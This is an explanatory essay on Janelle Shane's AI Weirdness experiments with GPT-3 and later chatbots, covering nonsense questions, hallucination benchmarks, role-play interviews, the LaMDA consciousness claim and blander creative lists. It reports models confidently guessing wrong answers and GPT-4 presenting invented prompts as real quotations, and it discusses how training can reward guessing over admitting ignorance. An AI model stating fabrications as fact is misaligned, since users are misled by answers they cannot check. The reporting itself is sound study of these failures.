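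GPT-3 also gave false answers to questions it recognised as sensible. It accepted all six of Sabeti's questions about physically impossible feats but got four wrong, answering, for example, that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox and that a person can walk to Mars.

Davis returned to the issue in June 2022, after a LessWrong forum user reported success with a similar prompt. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) therefore let it answer the question, reply "I don't know" to a meaningful question it couldn't answer, or reply "yo be real" to pure nonsense. He published every question he ran with this prompt.

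Asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, GPT-3 dismissed the question as nonsense. It gave no answer on whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. When it did answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. One error was predicting a solar eclipse in Buffalo on 7 April 2024, straight after correctly predicting one for the 8th. Davis judged that it was doing better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

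His test isn't a direct repeat of Sabeti's, as it used a different prompt and came two years later. But in both tests, a prompt could make GPT-3 decline to answer, and the model then declined some questions it should have answered. The answers Shane got about horses' eyes are poor evidence of what GPT-3 had learned, since a few serious examples would probably have corrected them. They are better evidence of what someone who simply typed in a question could expect in 2020, with no warning of which answers to distrust.

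### Measuring the guesses

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested whether models imitate falsehoods along with everything else, using 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception or superstition. The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged careful answers, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. Shane's explanation predicts this, since a better imitator of the web also picks up more of its misconceptions. The scores exaggerate the problem somewhat because the researchers chose part of the set by discarding questions that GPT-3 got right. The results also don't explain why GPT-3 said that a horse has four eyes, since that isn't a popular belief.

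Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a cause of false answers that applies even when nobody has written the falsehood down. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model has little information to learn from if the fact appears only once in its training text. They argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear just once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

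Their other argument, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *AA-Omniscience*, is that most tests reward guessing over admitting ignorance, and that this reinforces overconfidence when developers train their models further after pretraining. Under ordinary marking, a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth making. This can't have caused Shane's results, because she used a base model of GPT-3, which hadn't been through that later training. It may help explain why models that have been through it still state falsehoods confidently.

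Jackson and colleagues, who work at the testing firm Artificial Analysis, built a test that removes the incentive. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, hard enough that only an expert in the field should know the answers. The model has no search tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if confident. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining scores nothing, so a guess pays on average only when it is more likely right than wrong. The test also yields a "hallucination rate":

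hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The hallucination rate excludes questions the model got right, so it measures how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the correct answer. In November 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and had a rate of 26%.

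Leading models still differed widely a year later. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% on a revised version of the test in October 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 59% in November, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

The revision itself affected the results. Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The table below combines the two sets of results. The last column and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from the published scores.

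| Model | Version of the test | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Earlier | 63% | 51% | about 19% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Earlier | 50% | 15% | about 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Revised | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Revised | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Revised | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

Argon's caution came with lower accuracy, but Carbon was ten points more accurate than Argon and still had the second-lowest rate of any model tested. Every model received the same instruction to decline when unsure, which serves roughly the same purpose as Cammarata's introduction, so the difference between 4% and 59% must come from the models and how their developers trained them. A language model therefore doesn't have to answer every question confidently, even though its training still starts with predicting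 text.

None of this implies that GPT-6.2 Astra would miscount a horse's eyes. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate in the November results, and most people couldn't have answered the questions GPT-6.2 Astra guessed at either. Its wrong answers are therefore harder to catch than Shane's four-eyed horse, which any reader could correct.

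## Role-play with GPT-3 and Shane's change of tone, 2020 to 2026

GPT-3 was much better at keeping up a voice than at answering questions. Shane noticed this in her first post about the model, *This is the OpenAI API. It makes spookily good twitter bots*, published on 11 June 2020, six days before her questions about horses. She wrote the first two lines of a chat in which a bot calls her a "foolish mortal" and introduces itself as the god of the internet. GPT-3 continued the chat in character, with the bot demanding worship and threatening her with a bot attack. When she told the bot to go ahead, GPT-3 wrote "(insert name of random bot here) attacks you!", leaving the placeholder unfilled.

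She also gave GPT-3 a few examples of messages rewritten in another style, followed by a polite office notice about dirty dishes in the sink. GPT-3's version threatened the staff with "dogs of war" and the anger of the gods. It kept the request to clean up but dropped the original's appeal to community spirit. In autumn 2021 she used the same method to make Halloween costumes sound more impressive, and a plan to dress as a vampire became a promise to display "vampiric prowesses".

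For the Twitter bot, Shane imitated @dog_rates, an account that introduces people's dogs and rates every one at least 10 out of 10. Earlier programs trained on such accounts had often strayed off topic, but GPT-3 needed only 15 example tweets. Shane put a name and a topic before each example, so she could also request a tweet about Godzilla and stomping. She judged about 19 in 20 of the dog tweets reasonable. The rest were far off target or mentioned drugs.

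When Shane tried the same thing with her own tweets, about a third of the results were entertaining, but only 1 in 20 was something she might plausibly have written. That rate isn't directly comparable with the one for dog tweets, which only had to be reasonable, while the imitations had to sound to Shane like her own writing. Her tweets also have no fixed format to copy. Even the dog tweets' success rate was too low for an unsupervised bot. At ten tweets a day, it would post something unsuitable about every other day.

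### Weirdness on request

In August 2020 Shane tried to get GPT-3 to write a whole post for AI Weirdness. She supplied a welcome and the start of a sentence about training a neural net to generate something. GPT-3's completions included random numbers between -1 and 1, and new examples of the British rail timetable. Other attempts explained the training at length without getting to the results.

She then wrote the introduction herself, falsely saying that she had trained a neural net on thousands of recipe names to invent new cakes. When she added that the results were terrible, GPT-3 listed "Dump With Brown Ink Shot Show Ball" and "Huge Aluminum Easy Nuts Beans Pancakes". When she wrote instead that the neural net had done a really good job, most of the names were sensible, such as "Cherry Lemon Cake". Given a third introduction, to a cooking blog about the most common American cakes, GPT-3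 listed angel food cake and German chocolate cake.

Shane kept the temperature the same, so the introduction probably caused the difference. But the introduction didn't give her complete control. The supposedly good list included "Tobacco Lime Cake" and "Mozilla Grape Cake", and the terrible one included "Butter Custard", which sounds fine.

Shane's older programs had been strange because they couldn't produce ordinary writing, but GPT-3 was strange at her request, and she wondered what that meant. It had learned from blog posts about simpler neural nets and could now imitate one. She suggested that the creative work might lie in steering models away from "inane imitations of the most ordinary human writing".

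If char-rnn had put aluminium in a pancake, that would have been a sign of how little it had learned about food. GPT-3 did so in a list introduced as terrible, which mainly shows that it could follow the introduction. The tobacco in the good list is better evidence of a weakness, because Shane had asked for cakes that could pass as real.

That October, according to AI Weirdness, she put the request for weirdness into a story. In the story, an AI asks for drawings of 31 things. GPT-3 wrote the list, which included "Juice For Humans" and "My Mandibles". Sometimes the human characters, Ito and Koval, interrupted the AI to tell it how weird it was being.

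### Reviews and lists

Later in 2020, Shane wrote on AI Weirdness that GPT-3's own recipes were "boringly plausible". She thought its Black Forest cake recipe would probably produce a cake. She hadn't posted any of them because they weren't funny. The linguist Gretchen McCulloch suggested having GPT-3 review char-rnn's recipes instead.

Shane's prompt contained two real recipes from a cooking website, each with three reviews by people, followed by a recipe by char-rnn. The first char-rnn recipe she tried was "Chocolate Chocolate Cake", whose ingredient list includes vanilla four times, a single egg yolk and no flour. The first two reviewers GPT-3 invented gave the cake five stars. The third gave it two and complained that it had "WAY too much flour".

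None of the reviewers Shane quoted was baffled by the dishes they had supposedly cooked. Her explanation was that real reviewers rarely complain about nonexistent ingredients, so GPT-3 had few such complaints to imitate. But one reviewer of a crabmeat dish called it a flop, suspected the measurements were wrong and objected to the claim that it served six, the yield char-rnn had given. The reviews also became more garbled as the recipes did, so GPT-3 was using the strangeness of the recipe to predict what came next, even though its reviewers didn't mention it.

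In late 2021 Shane found that lists still went wrong with the largest GPT-3 model, as they had with GPT-2. She illustrated her AI Weirdness post with instructions for an "Intimidating Sponge Cake", which end with "Hide it all under a carpet."

### Interview with a squirrel

In June 2022 a Google engineer said that LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, was conscious, and cited an interview in which the model described the experience. Shane was "entirely unconvinced", and explained in her AI Weirdness post *Interview with a squirrel* that these models can also describe the experience of being a squirrel.

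Shane wrote an introduction to each interview and all the reporter's questions, and published GPT-3's answers unedited. The squirrel said it enjoyed running, jumping and eating, and invited doubters to come and see for themselves. The tyrannosaurus gave the same invitation, denied that it wanted to eat the visitors, and claimed to know nothing about an incident the previous week. The Chicago River said it didn't mind the green dye on St Patrick's Day.

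GPT-3 also defended these identities under questioning. When the reporter asked how it could be both an AI and the Chicago River, it answered that it lived in a virtual world, where it had been programmed to be the river. In another interview, it had started out piloting a vacuum cleaner and had later diverted a fleet of self-driving trucks to avoid a crack in the pavement, a decision it stood by. GPT-3 could defend premises that Shane had made up, so an AI that defends its own consciousness just as firmly may not be sincere, even if it seems to be.

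Shane anticipated the objection that her questions were leading, and replied that interviews with supposedly conscious AIs use leading questions too. GPT-3's training text also contained many examples of how people expect a conscious AI to talk, which the model could imitate.

Her argument can be put in terms of probability. A model's claim to be conscious should change someone's opinion only if a conscious model would be more likely to make it:

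odds after the claim = odds before × P(claim if conscious) / P(claim if not conscious)

Suppose that, given a suitable introduction, a conscious model would claim to be conscious 99% of the time and an unconscious one 95% of the time. The claim would then raise the odds that the model is conscious by a factor of only 1.04. GPT-3 readily described lives it didn't have, as a squirrel, a dinosaur and a river, which is reason to think the second percentage is high.

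Shane's interviews are a good reason to give little weight to a model's claims of consciousness when they are obtained in this way. But the interviews don't settle whether those claims are false, or prove that no language model could be conscious. An actor can give a convincing interview as a squirrel while being conscious throughout, and a conscious model trained on the same text as GPT-3 might give the same answers. Anyone can establish that GPT-3 isn't a squirrel, but there is no agreed test for consciousness. Shane also hadn't interviewed LaMDA itself.

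### Socks and sameness

Shane's comparison of the models' ideas for novelty socks shows how their inventions became more conventional. She wrote short descriptions of 14 socks she liked, under a heading about the ten most unusual patterns, and had several models continue the list. The table lists the 2020 models in order of size, followed by two later ones.

| Model | Examples of its socks | Shane's opinion |
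|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada, 2020 | A million memory sticks made from stars | Barely follows the prompt, and may not be describing socks |
| GPT-3 Babbage, 2020 | Violins and prawns; robots posing with butter | Better, but many would be hard to draw |
| GPT-3 Curie, 2020 | Grinning neutrinos with dirty fingers | Slightly more coherent |
| GPT-3 DaVinci, 2020 | A unicorn riding a rainbow; goats in party hats | A mixture of common trends that tries too hard |
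| GPT-3 DaVinci, 2022 | Turtles with top hats | Often remixes images already found on socks |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | Sloths in tuxedos; pandas in party hats | Keeps returning to alliterative animals |

ChatGPT was the hardest to steer. When Shane asked for anything except alliterative animals, she still got them, and at one point they were all hoofed, including "Kudu karaoke" and "Oryx outing". When she phrased the request better, she got llamas, cactuses and cats playing the piano, which reminded her of a website from the early 2000s.

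Shane explained that a model asked for the most unusual socks is reproducing part of an old web page about unusual socks. The better it does this, the more familiar the socks are. She concluded that for generating new things, "glitchiness is a good thing".

The comparison supports her claim about ChatGPT more than her claim about the 2020 models. She published roughly a tenth of the socks, leaving out many that made no sense or seemed offensive. She also said that the 2020 DaVinci had produced some very weird socks, which she kept for paying supporters, and that she had included the predictable ones "to make a point". The drop in novelty between Curie and DaVinci was therefore probably smaller than it appears in the table. With ChatGPT, the problem continued after she explicitly asked it to stop.

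Every year since 2019, Shane had used language models to generate October drawing prompts for what she calls Botober. In AI Weirdness' *Botober 2023* (2023), she called that year one of the hardest yet, because developers had adjusted the chatbots to produce "generic, predictable text". GPT-4 kept making alphabetical, alliterative lists. When she told it to stop, it generated a polite agreement, but its output then got worse.

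She had more success asking GPT-4 to list her earlier prompts, because it made up new ones and presented them as quotations. Her favourites came from doing this at a temperature of 1.2, which produced "Aerodynamic Potato" and "Mail cannot bleed". GPT-4 could evidently still produce strange phrases, but they were further down its list of probable continuations. Longer answers at that temperature soon became incoherent.

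Microsoft's Bing chat, which also ran on GPT-4, recalled a few real prompts, including "sluggalope", then made up others, such as a llama with a monocle. Google's Bard offered a mummy, a graveyard and a black cat. Shane pointed out that the models were losing the style of her lists as well as the facts about them. She thought some loss was inevitable when a developer tries to fit the internet into a language model, and that this experiment illustrated what gets lost.

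Her lists have no human baseline, so they can't show that people would have come up with more varied socks. Researchers have since studied this narrowing of output, which they call mode collapse. Gwern Branwen's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists a 2025 study by Moon and colleagues that compares people's writing with ChatGPT's to study a "homogenizing effect" on creative diversity. It also lists a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on ways to make models' answers more varied.

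### Shane's change of tone

GPT-3 impressed Shane when she first tried it. In the Twitter bot post, she promised many more posts and said she would be "building a lot of neat stuff" with it. Within months she began to have reservations. In August 2020 she wasn't sure how she felt about GPT-3 imitating her blog, and wrote that neural nets have "terrible taste".

The arrival of chatbots made Shane more critical. In 2023 she wrote that ChatGPT could sound very knowledgeable, except on topics the reader knew well. Her example was tic-tac-toe, at which it "confidently lost every single one" of their games. Teaching slides from Northeastern University (2023) made a similar comparison, putting the candy heart messages she had generated with char-rnn beside ChatGPT's and describing commercial AIs as "confident bullshitters, not bumbling failures". Shane later called much AI-generated material "derivative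 sludge", though she enjoyed the nonsensical labels that the image generator DALL-E 3 put on birds and chocolates.

Shane gave the fullest account of her views in an interview with Scientific American, "Has Generative AI Lost Its Strange Charm?", which the magazine printed in a special edition dated March 2025. The interview mentions Gemini, the name Google gave Bard in February 2024, so the online version probably appeared between then and March 2025. Shane said that she dearly loved the half-garbled text of her early programs, and that it was "almost a shame" that newer ones were so coherent. She suspected that an AI's pickup lines would now be a depressing remix of ones from the internet.

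Shane's taste changed less than the models did. She was already complaining of boring sentences in October 2020. She had always looked for differences between machine and human writing, and there were now fewer obvious ones.

Her worries changed more. In 2019 she worried mostly about what people might do with GPT-2, such as filling forums with bots. By the time of the Scientific American interview, people were selling AI-generated guides to mushroom hunting that contained dangerous advice. Shane said she hadn't predicted this, or how willing people would be to use text that was wrong or a waste of time to read. She thought the text's coherence made the problem worse because it led people to trust the answers.

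Shane approved of using AI for voicemail transcription, where a listener can always play the message, and for drug research in which scientists test its suggestions in a laboratory. But she advised against using generative AI for anything that depends on a correct answer, for the same reason she had given in June 2020. Her advice now looks too strict as a general rule, since some models decline to answer most of the questions they would get wrong.

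Shane also told the magazine that the kinds of mistakes had stayed the same since the beginning. This fits the confident falsehoods and the lists that drift off topic, but the misspellings and shapeless recipes of char-rnn had largely disappeared by GPT-3.

She responded to the chatbots' blandness by going back to the misspellings. She called her October 2024 list a "throwback" to very small language models. A year later, in *Botober 2025* (2025), she wrote that there was "something special about the tiny guys". She trained char-rnn on about 800 of the jello recipes her readers had sent in 2020, and it produced a "One Banana Salad" with no bananas. She considered these recipes even harder to understand than GPT-2's, which was an advantage for her purposes.

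Others now share her preference. Feeling Digital's *Let AI Be Weird*, a commentary on the blandness of AI prose, mentions Shane's work and argues that AI weirdness "would be an improvement".

For October 2026 she first tried Google's language model Gemma 3, according to AI Weirdness (2026). She gave up when it suggested "The Autumnal Autumning" twice in one list, and trained char-rnn on 42,000 racehorse names instead. But her favourite October list was the one from 2022, when the GPT models were "small enough to be absolutely bonkers". When she tried Gemma 3, it had been out for more than a year and was much smaller than the leading models, so her failure with it is little evidence of how they would have handled the same request.
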